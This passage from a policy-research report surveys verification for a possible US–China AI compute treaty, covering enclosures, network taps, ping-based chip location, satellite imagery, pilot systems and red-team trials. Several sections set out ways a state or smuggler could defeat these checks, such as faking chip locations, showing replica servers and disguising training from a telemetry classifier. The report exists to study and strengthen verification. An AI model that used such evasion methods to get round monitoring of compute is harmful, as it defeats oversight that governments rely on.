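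A tamper-responding enclosure needs a different test, because a state will probably get into one eventually. The test should measure how long each further chip takes after the first success. Suppose a state has expelled the inspectors and wants 100,000 working chips. If a trained team needs a day to free each chip, a hundred teams will need 1,000 days. If it takes an hour, they will finish in about six weeks. The enclosure has failed in both cases, but in the first, other governments have almost three years to respond.

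### Whether accelerators need enclosures at all

If the treaty relies on reports from the chips, enclosing the accelerators helps protect the keys that sign those reports. A report is only as trustworthy as its signing key, and the owner can reach that key unless something prevents it. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that physical attacks have weakened the secure enclaves of Nvidia, AMD and Intel so much that, on two blockchain services, untrusted users could present the cryptographic proofs of security themselves.

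A tamper-resistant enclosure doesn't protect against flaws already inside it. It would seal in any backdoor added at the factory and make it harder for either side to look for one. The IBM 4758's software leaked secrets despite its enclosure, and a treaty would not have changed that. On-chip guarantees therefore need trustworthy manufacturing and software as well as enclosures.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* avoids most of these problems because its design does not depend on the accelerators' own attestations. Cankaya's system relies on taps, recomputation and physical monitoring, so seals, PUFs and signing keys are not its only defence. A prover would gain very little by stealing a key from an accelerator, because no part of the verdict depends on that key.

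But this system also has sensitive equipment, because the verifier's hash processors and audit computers sit in the prover's building. A prover who secretly replaced a hash processor could send the verifier fingerprints of invented traffic. These machines therefore need a guard, a camera, a sealed case or all three. MIRI's plan for blocking side channels also includes cheap enclosures, along with sensors and surprise inspections.

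Cankaya's approach still makes the enclosure problem much smaller. According to the estimate for external taps, about 150 FPGAs could hash the traffic of 200,000 chips, so the verifier would have over a thousand times fewer devices to protect. The FPGAs also run cooler than AI chips and rarely need replacing when the AI hardware changes. With modest changes, existing security-module technology might suit them, though it clearly doesn't suit a B200.

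Physical monitoring has a different weakness because it works only while the monitors are present. If a government expels them, the cameras are cut off and the accelerators keep running without restrictions. FlexHEG chips would stop when their authorisation expired, unless the state could open the enclosures faster than the other side could react. No arrangement of taps and guards can shut the chips down this way, which is the best reason to keep working on tamper-responding enclosures.

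Even FlexHEG's supporters don't rely on the enclosure alone. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes linking the chips' signed reports to tamper-evident cameras and access logs for the whole building. An owner would then have to both defeat the chip and falsify the record of who approached it, which would be harder than doing either alone, provided the cameras don't depend on keys that the same attack would reveal.

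For a treaty signed in the next few years, it probably makes sense to enclose the taps and audit computers first, since there are few of them and existing enclosure technology is nearly suitable. Inspectors could watch the accelerators in the meantime. Both governments would have to accept that such a treaty could detect cheating but would no longer control the chips once the inspectors left.

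## Evidence from systems already in use

A few verification tools have already been used outside the laboratory. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have kept moving them there, so officials and chipmakers have had to work on locating chips. Analysts have also learned to follow the construction of large data centres from satellite images. In both cases, the opponents were weaker than a state trying to cheat on a treaty would be.

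### Timing a chip's reply

The usual name for timed location checks is ping-based location verification. A "landmark" server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

d = 200 × t / 2 kilometres

away. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables rarely run straight and routers take up some of the time.

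A cheat can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the signal travel faster than physics allows. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little. Suppose a buyer declares that a chip is in Singapore but moves it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. The round trip through fibre from a landmark server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds, whereas it should take only a few if the chip had stayed in the city.

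When the prover is a state, the verifier should assume a faster signal speed, because a state might be able to build a private radio link. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the 10-millisecond reply would then show only that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, which is still enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen.

The bigger problem is still that an attacker may extract the chip's key. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead. Their proof of concept recognised previously fingerprinted chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. To verify a treaty, the method would have to work on hundreds of thousands of chips and withstand engineers' attempts to imitate a fingerprint.

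### Cost and accuracy

The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The other methods, including satellite positioning, inventory software and video inspections, fell short on security, and some had other faults. Feldgoise explained these results to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

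The CSET researchers then compared the two remaining methods, inspections and pings, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The ranking therefore doesn't seem to depend on the particular costs assumed, though a simulation can't show how many smugglers would learn to defeat the pings.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that setting up a system and maintaining it for several years would cost under $1 million. CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and recommends using pings to generate leads for inspectors to follow up.

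CSET also argues that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Light in fibre travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so a small unexplained delay is enough to make the location uncertain.

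False leads could also be a problem. If one chip in a thousand wrongly appeared to be out of place each month, a system covering a million chips would produce 1,000 false leads a month. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to investigate them, and its resources are "extremely constrained", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

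### What Nvidia has released

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across data centres. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May that it was generally available for free. The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

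On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data centre chips and lets customers verify their locations for BIS audits. Nvidia did not give a start date or list the chips the requirement would cover.

Signed replies work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. They don't work on the older H100, so a treaty body would need another way to track much of the existing stock of chips.

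A deployment on 100,000 chips is by far the largest trial that any tool in this field has had. It should show how often legitimately held chips fail to reply and how much delay ordinary networks add, which no bench test can measure well. But until now customers have chosen whether to install the software, and those with smuggled chips had a strong reason not to. Even if the tool were compulsory, a dishonest cloud company could hide diverted chips by running it only on the chips it had kept, unless Nvidia compared the results with its sales records. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

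### The Chip Security Act

As of early December 2026, no US law requires location checks. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would come closest to requiring them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 26 March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Supporters have since tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip restrictions for that bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

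Even if the act passes, it may not lead to a ping system. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, pings are one of about four options in the committee's text. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year to impose the requirement. Another option is "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" doesn't mean random or unannounced, so an owner could remove evidence before an audit. This seems right, and it would be a serious flaw in a treaty too.

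In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's staff had privately said they could do the tracking, though never in writing. Since the announcement about neoclouds, it is hard to defend calling the basic technology infeasible, though "untested" is fairer if it means untested against a capable attacker.

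### Smugglers and states

Enforcement so far has relied mostly on older methods, such as licences, tips and occasional checks on buyers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI compute. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted chips were still getting past export controls.

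Epoch AI's estimate spans a range of 1.3 million chips. A treaty's chip count would have to be hundreds of times more precise, because a cluster of a few thousand chips is enough for what Baker and colleagues call large-scale use.

Smugglers can defeat the checks relatively cheaply. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes how they can pass an inspection by displaying non-functional replica servers while the real ones go elsewhere. Pings would help because a replica has no key to sign a reply with, and inspectors could request a signed reply from every board they sample.

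Pings are much less useful for chips in transit or in a warehouse, since a chip has to be running to reply. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) reports that American authorities have dealt with this by hiding trackers in selected shipments, in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. Hidden trackers work against people who aren't looking for them, but a government that had signed a treaty would search every crate and might treat a tracker as espionage.

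Unlike most smugglers, a state also has laboratories that can attack a chip's key, and it can order every company on its territory to cooperate. It may make its own chips, which would not answer an American company's pings. Voltgrid News relays a similar warning that a rival with enough resources could fake a chip's location.

Verifying a treaty would also require more precise chip locations than export control does. An export official wants to know whether a chip has reached China, and accuracy to within 20 miles is usually enough for that. Under a treaty with China, most of the relevant chips would be there legitimately, and the verifier would want to know whether they were in the declared building or in an undeclared one across town. Pings can't settle that unless they become much more accurate.

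CSET recommends that a trusted third party certified by BIS operate the servers, which avoids conflicts of interest among American companies. That recommendation would need to change too, because China would hardly accept an operator that an American agency had certified. Landmark servers in China would themselves need protection from tampering.

A treaty would make location checks easier in one respect. If a chip in China stops replying today, BIS may have no way to follow up. A treaty could give inspectors the right to visit promptly and could count unexplained silence as a violation. Inspectors would then use location checks mainly to decide where to go, which is less demanding than using them to prove compliance.

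Even a perfect location system would leave most of the verification problem unsolved. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, reassures chip owners that the location software would not reveal what models their chips are training or what computations they are running. This addresses privacy concerns well, but it also means that location checks cannot expose a secret job on a declared cluster, though they can help expose a hidden cluster.

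Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore. Its location ping would be the same whether it was running cloud services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

### Data centres seen from orbit

Analysts can use satellite images to look for sites whose chips don't answer pings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) examined how much can be learned from commercial images of "hyperscale" data centres, those with a capacity of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. When each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less, analysts can usually recognise the large, flat-roofed halls, the transformers, the rows of backup generators and the cooling towers with big circular fans. A building of similar size with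 only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

The study covers two sites, Khazna's data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Images taken over months or years show how construction is progressing, and they revealed inconsistencies between what companies had announced and what was happening at the sites. A treaty verifier could use such images to check part of a declaration without asking for access. Commercial images are also fairly cheap, at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

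However, both sites were public knowledge, and neither owner was trying to hide theirs. The study is good evidence that analysts can describe a data centre at a known address, but weaker evidence that they could find a secret one. A better test would be to have analysts search a whole region without a list of its data centres, and then count the ones they missed.

Some of the telltale features can be missing without any intent to deceive. The Federation of American Scientists notes that substations in hot countries may be indoors, that water-cooled chillers usually are, and that the power plant may be elsewhere. A state that knew what analysts look for could do all of this on purpose, and could also hide heat using the methods Wasil and colleagues suggest.

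Satellite images also can't show chips that are indoors. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that it is difficult to work out from above how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites can't observe indoor hardware but thinks they can support broad estimates of a site's capacity.

The size threshold may matter more than either point. An H100 needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. A 50-megawatt site could therefore run about 33,000 of them, while a cluster of 5,000 would need only about 7.5 megawatts. A data centre that small might fit inside an existing city building, where, according to the study, the usual visual signs would probably be unclear. Satellites could make the largest projects hard to hide, but verifying a treaty that covers clusters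 of a few thousand chips would require another way to find them. The problem gets worse as new chips do more computing per watt.

### Secure data centres built from proven parts

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) makes a much stronger claim about readiness. It proposes purpose-built facilities that would protect trained AI models against the most advanced states, and says they "can be built today with proven technologies". The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. For the most critical components, it uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification.

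RAND acknowledges that the facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so they wouldn't suit most commercial work. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments, and urges organisations to begin detailed design and prototyping. The individual technologies are proven, but organisations would still have to show that they work together in a complete facility.

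The design, like the shielded racks that AI companies want as protection against theft, is meant for an owner who wants the security to work. Under a treaty, the owner would be the suspect and could have built in a secret exception from the start. A facility that kept every foreign spy out would also make it harder for a foreign inspector to find out what was running inside.

RAND's design may be more useful for sites where the two sides carry out confidential checks, such as Cankaya's audit room or a mutually verified data centre. These sites must keep secrets in, let only short verdicts out and run a small set of agreed programs. Limited connectivity and fixed software would seriously handicap a cloud company, but an audit room needs both. However, the two governments would have to examine the design together and watch each other build it, and RAND's proven technologies were not developed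 for joint ownership with a rival government.

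## Pilot systems on real servers

In a demonstration by *Fides*, the open-source testbed for Plan A, a simulated device is declared to be running only inference but also runs a hidden training step. One round of spot checks has about a 46% chance of catching it, so ten rounds have a chance of 1 − 0.54^10, or more than 99.7%. The software also passes all 108 of its own tests. But it generates the chip activity it checks, and nobody on the project has connected it to real chips yet.

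A pilot runs the parts of a verification system together on real servers for weeks or months. This can expose problems that simulations and tests of single components would miss.

### What component tests miss

A network tap and a recomputation program could each pass every laboratory test and still fail as a pair because their records don't match. The tap records packets of text, whereas DiFR, the recomputation method that checks how a model chose each token, needs the tokens themselves and the random seed. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so the prover also has to save the tokens and show which packets carried them.

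Small error rates also add up. Suppose each record goes through capture, hashing, storage, retrieval and rerunning, and each step fails once in 10,000 times. Together, these failures would spoil about one honest record in 2,000, so an audit of 3,000 records would probably turn up one or two that an honest prover couldn't explain.

To be 95% confident that fewer than one honest answer in a million fails the check, engineers need about three million honest answers without a false alarm. At the serving speeds that DeepSeek has published, a rack of 32 chips would write that many 500-token answers in about nine hours. Rerunning them would cost a few thousand dollars. But the calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, and answers from one rack on one night are too alike for that. A software update could make thousands of honest answers fail at once. A pilot therefore has to run through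 several updates and some hardware failures before its false-alarm rate is very informative.

Most cost estimates for taps leave out staffing. Cankaya estimated that the parts for tapping the external traffic of a 200,000-chip data centre would cost $885,000. Staffing a single guard post day and night takes about five people. At $150,000 each, that comes to $750,000 a year, nearly as much as all the tap hardware. It is hard to say how many posts a site would need until somebody has run one.

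Staff will also need procedures for routine events. When a technician replaces a failed board, somebody has to watch, record the new board's identity and account for the gap in the records. At the failure rate that Cankaya and colleagues took from Meta's records, a data centre with 200,000 chips could have 96 failures a day. Watching for half an hour after each failure would occupy six inspectors working eight-hour shifts, or twelve if both governments wanted somebody present. Even if many failures needed only a restart, supervision that is easy on one rack could become one of the system's larger running costs at this scale.

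### Amodo's pilot

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the pilot closest to a complete system, which combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

Amodo's choice of parts is sensible. Karvonen and colleagues had already tested DiFR on H200s. DiFR also tolerates rounding differences, so Amodo can begin without first making every answer exactly reproducible.

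Amodo described the pilot after the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, while its engineers were still building it, and gave no results for the combined system. The firm's published measurements cover individual components, such as hashing packets on a fast link and wiping the memory of a hobby computer. Its work on packet hashing, power analysis, tap design and memory wipes continues separately from the pilot.

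Outside interest in these systems has grown faster than the evidence for them. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), an article in *TIME*, describes a small group of engineers whose technology could make a slowdown possible. The show notes for the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China #3* call Amodo's verifier the closest existing technology to an "auditor's bill of rights", the host's idea for checks between the two countries. That may well be true, but the verifier has few competitors, and the closest available prototype can still be far from adequate.

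The tools a pilot needs also depend on which claim it is meant to verify. Amodo says it needs guidance from companies and governments about which claims to prioritise, because some tools are general-purpose while others serve only one claim. Taps and DiFR are best suited to showing that a particular approved model generated the answers leaving a rack. To show that the rack did no training while it was otherwise idle, engineers would probably have to add power analysis or memory wipes to the pilot.

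The pilot's most useful results would be the routine measurements that treaty planners need: what share of the traffic the taps captured, how many honest answers failed and under which software versions, how much the monitoring slowed the rack, and how many hours people spent on it. A report that gave only the detection rate for a few known tricks would mostly repeat what the laboratory tests have already found.

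### The 17 workstreams

Amodo has also reviewed the state of the 17 engineering workstreams that Plan A's taps and recomputation would need. *Fides* lists all 17 and gives individual grades for these nine:

| Workstream | Problem to solve | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation algorithms | Telling honest answers from false ones when rerunning them | Active |
| Inference reproducibility workarounds | Coping with the rounding differences in today's software | Active |
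| Reproducible inference stack | Building software that gives the same result every time | Not started |
| Network reproducibility | Matching a message to its record when the packets differ | Not started |
| New tap types and bandwidth limits | Committing to traffic and restricting its speed | Not started |
| Recomputation server security | Stopping anyone from altering the machines that do the checking | Not on track |
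| Verification reporting | Stopping anyone from rewriting past findings | Not on track |
| Side-channel wardens | Finding or erasing hidden signals | Not on track |
| Memory wipes | Proving that a server holds nothing undeclared | Uncertain |

The other eight are:

- passive optical taps
- tap installation
- capturing the recomputation servers' traffic
- the path from a bank of stored models to the inference machines
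- physical security and audits
- side-channel shielding
- recomputation algorithms for frontier models
- red-teaming of recomputation.

Overall, *Fides* grades 4 workstreams as active, 6 as not started, 7 as not on track and 1 as uncertain. That makes 18 grades for 17 workstreams, probably because memory wipes are counted both as uncertain and in one of the other groups. Whether the total is 17 or 18, more than two-thirds of the workstreams are not on track or not started.

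Laboratory researchers, through TOPLOC and DiFR, have done most to advance the two workstreams in the table with active work. A first pilot also needs these two most. Amodo can use workarounds for rounding on its own rack because its engineers choose the software. A treaty verifier would have more reason to want exact reproduction, since it would have less control over the software, but the workstream that covers exact reproduction hadn't started.

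Six of the 17 workstreams are entirely physical, and *Fides* excludes them as beyond any software project. They include installing taps, shielding racks and auditing buildings, and they need workshops, parts and permission to work in somebody's data centre. A pilot host could give that permission, which is often the hardest of the three for a small firm to get.

Critics have used the review against Plan A. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that the plan calls for declarations and retrofits covering about 99% of the world's AI compute, while core work on physical inspection, side-channel protection, reporting and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. Friedman objects that the scenario still moves from immature prototypes to reciprocal inspections.

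Plan A's supporters can reply that its deal comes in 2029, so the parts need not be finished in 2026. This is a reasonable answer for the workstreams graded "not started", but a weaker one for those graded "not on track", which are presumably behind Plan A's own schedule. The review is therefore evidence that the plan needs more money and people than it has, and weaker evidence that the plan can't work.

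Amodo also builds equipment for the field it is grading. It could attract customers if its technology looks promising, or research funding if a lot of work remains, so its low grades are not clearly against its interest. A grade of "Active" is particularly weak evidence of progress, because it means only that somebody is working on the problem. A second engineering team could make the review much more informative by attaching a test to each workstream, such as hashing 200-byte packets at full speed, and reporting whether anyone has passed it.

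### What the United States and China might try first

Most American proposals for cooperation with China begin with talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, suggests sharing limited information about emerging threats and about good ways to detect and reduce dangerous AI capabilities. The two countries could also compare how they test models for abilities such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Carnegie would use the official dialogue for this and leave less sensitive subjects to "Track II" talks, which are unofficial meetings of experts from both countries. The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, wanted the two presidents to issue a joint statement after the September dialogue.

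The host of The Cognitive Revolution proposes that Washington unilaterally clarify that its chip restrictions aren't meant to interfere with joint research on AI safety. He also hopes for jointly controlled research computers and confidential checks of each side's claims, but doesn't expect either soon.

These steps are feasible largely because neither country has to let the other's equipment into its buildings. Shared tests would still help a treaty, since a rule that data centres may run only approved models needs agreed tests for approving them. But they would give neither country any experience of running a data centre with the other's tap installed.

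In a paper for the Safe AI Forum, published on 24 November 2026, Shih and other Chinese and Western researchers examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. They discuss "oversight-based", "proof-based" and "infrastructure-based" verification, which, judging by the names, rely mainly on people, cryptography and data-centre equipment respectively. They also consider how the two countries could conduct verification research and development that both would trust. Because both groups signed the same text, it is better evidence of what they can both accept than of what either would choose to do first.

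Shih and colleagues cautiously conclude that practical arrangements will require further research, testing, and engagement with public authorities and industry. Still, joint research could ease mutual distrust in a way that Amodo's pilot can't, because engineers who have built a tap together will at least know what to look for.

A joint pilot could avoid most of the secrecy problem by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on prompts written for the pilot. This would expose no secret weights or customer data. The teams would still reveal something about how well they can attack each other's equipment, which is probably why governments would hesitate over even a pilot this modest.

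The official channel is also fragile. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that any talks on AI safety are vulnerable to worries about intent, access, verification, security and relative advantage. China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but Washington issued no matching statement until the White House announced the dialogue in September.

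Harack and colleagues argue that near-term research and government policy can reduce the cost and security worries of later verification, which is a reason to start the engineering anyway. They also expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices used in sensitive areas such as weapons, so a first joint pilot would do better to use an ordinary civilian server.

### A host without frontier labs

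A third country could host pilots while the two rivals are still talking. *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, proposes that Australia host them. The government would support voluntary pilots in which data-centre operators install verification instruments and give researchers access. Australia has 160 data centres and 90 more in development, so engineers could fit some instruments during construction instead of retrofitting them.

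The proposal includes a research programme that two bodies would jointly design. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office handles the country's nuclear and chemical obligations and already researches verification techniques with universities. The AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in December 2025 with $29.9 million in funding over four years, has connections to AI companies but no explicit mandate for verification. One suggested project would test power monitoring in working facilities, because early results indicate that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing.

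Australia has no leading AI company, so, as the Lowy Institute points out, it has no domestic lab to favour and no frontier programme that could benefit from a rival's secrets. But it is an American ally, and the institute concedes in the same article that China and the United States are unlikely to trust it equally. A parallel pilot in a country with closer ties to China might help, provided that both pilots used the same design and published their results in the same form.

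The article relies heavily on Australia's record with nuclear test bans. In 1996 Australia rescued the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from deadlock by taking the text directly to the UN General Assembly, and it now hosts 21 of the monitoring system's facilities, the third most of any country. The comparison works better for diplomacy than for engineering, because a seismic station in the Northern Territory can detect an explosion on another continent, while a tap in a Sydney data centre can't detect what is running in Shenzhen. Australian pilots would produce experience, trained staff and perhaps a trusted design, but other countries would still have to allow the equipment into their data centres.

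Voluntary hosts would be cooperative, so pilots on their servers could measure cost and false alarms, which depend on honest operation, but could not show how a government would try to defeat a tap.

### From one rack to a joint exercise

Larger pilots test different things than smaller ones, so it makes sense to increase their size in steps. The chip numbers below are illustrative. The traffic figures scale up Cankaya's estimate for external traffic, and the failure figures use the rate from Meta's records.

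| Step | Size | Conditions | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rack | 32 chips | 0.1 gigabits per second of traffic, one failure every two months | Do the taps, records and recomputation work together without accusing honest operators? |
| One cluster | 5,000 chips | 15 gigabits per second, two or three failures a day | Does the system keep working through constant repairs and software updates? |
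| One data centre | 100,000 chips | 300 gigabits per second, about 48 failures a day | Can staff show that every cable has a tap, and what does the whole operation cost? |
| Joint exercise | Any of these | Two governments examine the same evidence | Do both sides reach the same verdict? |

A pilot on one rack can show whether the records match, and mistakes at that scale have small consequences. It is a weak test of capacity, because a rack serving a language model sends out far less data than the 400 gigabits per second in Amodo's hashing test. A rack also has few enough cables for one person to check them all in a morning.

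A cluster of 5,000 chips is about the size that Baker and colleagues call large-scale, so this would be the smallest pilot on a system that a treaty might cover. Failures would occur roughly every ten hours, too often for staff to improvise each repair. The engineers would learn whether false alarms tend to involve replaced boards and updated software, which would give them a way to investigate an alarm before anybody calls it cheating.

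At the scale of a data centre, the hard part is making sure that every cable is tapped. Somebody would have to trace the wiring, watch the contractors and repeat the job whenever the owner changed the layout. A pilot at this scale would also give the first realistic figure for staffing costs, which may matter more than the price of the hardware. An operator might accept those costs in one building to support the research but refuse to pay them in twenty.

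The joint exercise doesn't have to wait for the data centre. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each measured the force of one nuclear explosion at the other's test site, without a full monitoring system. Two years later, they brought into force a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests. Relations had also improved a great deal by then, but the experiment helped by giving negotiators measurements that scientists from both countries had seen taken.

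An AI version could begin with one server rack in each country. Organisers would plant a few false declarations and a few genuine faults in the records without telling the teams which were which. Each team would examine the evidence separately and write its verdict. The main results would be how often the teams disagreed and whether either mistook a fault for cheating. This would test some of what Friedman says the parties would still have to trust, such as standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. It couldn't show why a state would keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power changed, which Friedman also asks.

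A pilot can grow from one rack to a whole building without becoming more robust or more precise, the two ways in which Amodo describes the field as advancing. A data centre might run its taps for a year with no trouble because nobody there wanted to defeat them. Skilled attackers should therefore start testing the system when it covers only one rack, while a design flaw is still easy to fix.

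## Red-team trials as a condition of readiness

In a red-team trial, an independent team tries to defeat a mechanism under agreed rules. Governments could use such a trial as a readiness gate, so that no tap, sensor or enclosure would count as ready for use until skilled attackers had tried and failed to defeat it. The trial would provide evidence of how the device performs against an opponent, which a technology readiness level leaves out.

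Baker and colleagues recommend a similar order of work. Engineers would first develop and pilot the mechanisms. "World-class" red teams would then attack them, perhaps inside intelligence agencies or in an international competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Large-scale manufacturing would come last. They recommend this order because the best attackers have little time to spare. A gate would be stricter than this sequence because it would allow manufacturing only if the attackers failed. An ordinary security firm could still attack the first rack and find the simple mistakes before the agencies get involved.

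Researchers haven't settled how to run these trials. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD) in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. The organisers listed how to evaluate verification tools against explicit adversaries as an open question.

### Lucid Computing's testbed

The closest thing to such a trial is in Europe. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a testbed inside a government-funded research institute that runs computing clusters. Lucid, a start-up, installs verification equipment on working servers and repairs whatever turns out to be broken. The institute controls the attacks and writes the test plan, which Lucid doesn't review in advance. The publication rules are fixed before testing begins and cover negative findings, so Lucid can't suppress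 a bad result. Amodo says the testbed is already operating.

The first version covers two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. Lucid wants the equipment to support claims about where the chips are, how their owner uses them and which model they have loaded. The evidence includes signed power readings, reports from the chips' secure enclaves, and network measurements that don't keep the traffic. A separate device compares this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs. The attackers can target the hardware, the software, the measurements or the network.

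Lucid has given itself 18 months to meet its targets. Its system must estimate computation from power use to within 10% of benchmark figures. It must also detect network traffic above the approved limits and unauthorised movement of the chips. Lucid must fix every serious vulnerability that the testers find.

These are sensible engineering targets, but a gate would have to be harder to pass. A 10% error hardly matters on 16 chips but would be far too large on a 100,000-chip cluster. Lucid could also meet the vulnerability target after any number of defeats, as long as it fixed the flaws responsible. A gate would require attackers to try again on the repaired system.

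The trial is more realistic because the institute runs the building, and under a treaty the host would be the likely attacker. But the institute volunteered for the project and presumably wants it to produce something useful, whereas a hostile government would choose its team and targets with a different aim.

Lucid says the project is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It cites Amodo's review, which grades red-teaming of recomputation as not started. Lucid plans to build recomputation prototypes that its partners can host on their research clusters for red teams to attack.

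No results from the testbed seem to be public yet. So far it is useful evidence that a builder can agree to let someone else plan the attacks and publish the outcome, but governments can't yet learn from it whether any of the mechanisms work.

Lucid Computing also has a more modest facility for outside researchers, which its *AI Infra Field Guide* describes as a single data-centre cabinet for work on power, networks and physical access. Lucid doesn't guarantee that the cabinet will have AI chips, so researchers could use it to practise attacks on cables and meters but not on a large AI cluster.

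### Five rounds against a classifier

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) systematically tested classifiers that detect AI training against disguised work, which earlier researchers hadn't done. They played attacker and defender in turn.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. In each of five rounds, they invented new ways to disguise training, tried them on the existing classifier, and then retrained it. They also measured how well the retrained classifier caught each type of disguise when its training data excluded that type. In the table, each range runs from the most successful disguise to the least successful.

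| Round | New disguises | Caught by the existing classifier | Caught after retraining, with that disguise left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combining methods on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading training over several chips | 71–100% | 100% |
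| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier's internals | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Suppose a government had used this experiment as a readiness gate and stopped after round four. The retrained classifier was catching at least 98% of that round's disguises without any examples of them, which would have looked like a pass. Then the attackers got access to the classifier's internals, and the detection rate for their best new disguise fell to 6%.

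Rahman and Tajdari call round five a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. That description seems fair when the adversary is a company. But stealing such things is part of an intelligence agency's job, so a treaty trial should give the attackers the internals from the start.

Disguised training across several chips was the easiest to catch, with detection rates of at least 99.6% in the final tests. This is encouraging because large training runs, which matter most to a treaty, all need many chips. However, all four multi-chip disguises date from round four, before the attackers had the internals, so detection of multi-chip training hasn't yet been tested against the best-informed attackers.

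The classifier also raises false alarms. It was right 98.2% of the time overall, but it labelled about 3% of the samples from other kinds of computing as training. If the same rate held across 100,000 chips doing permitted work, each check would flag about 3,000 of them. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator can adjust the threshold, though reducing false alarms would cause the classifier to miss more training.

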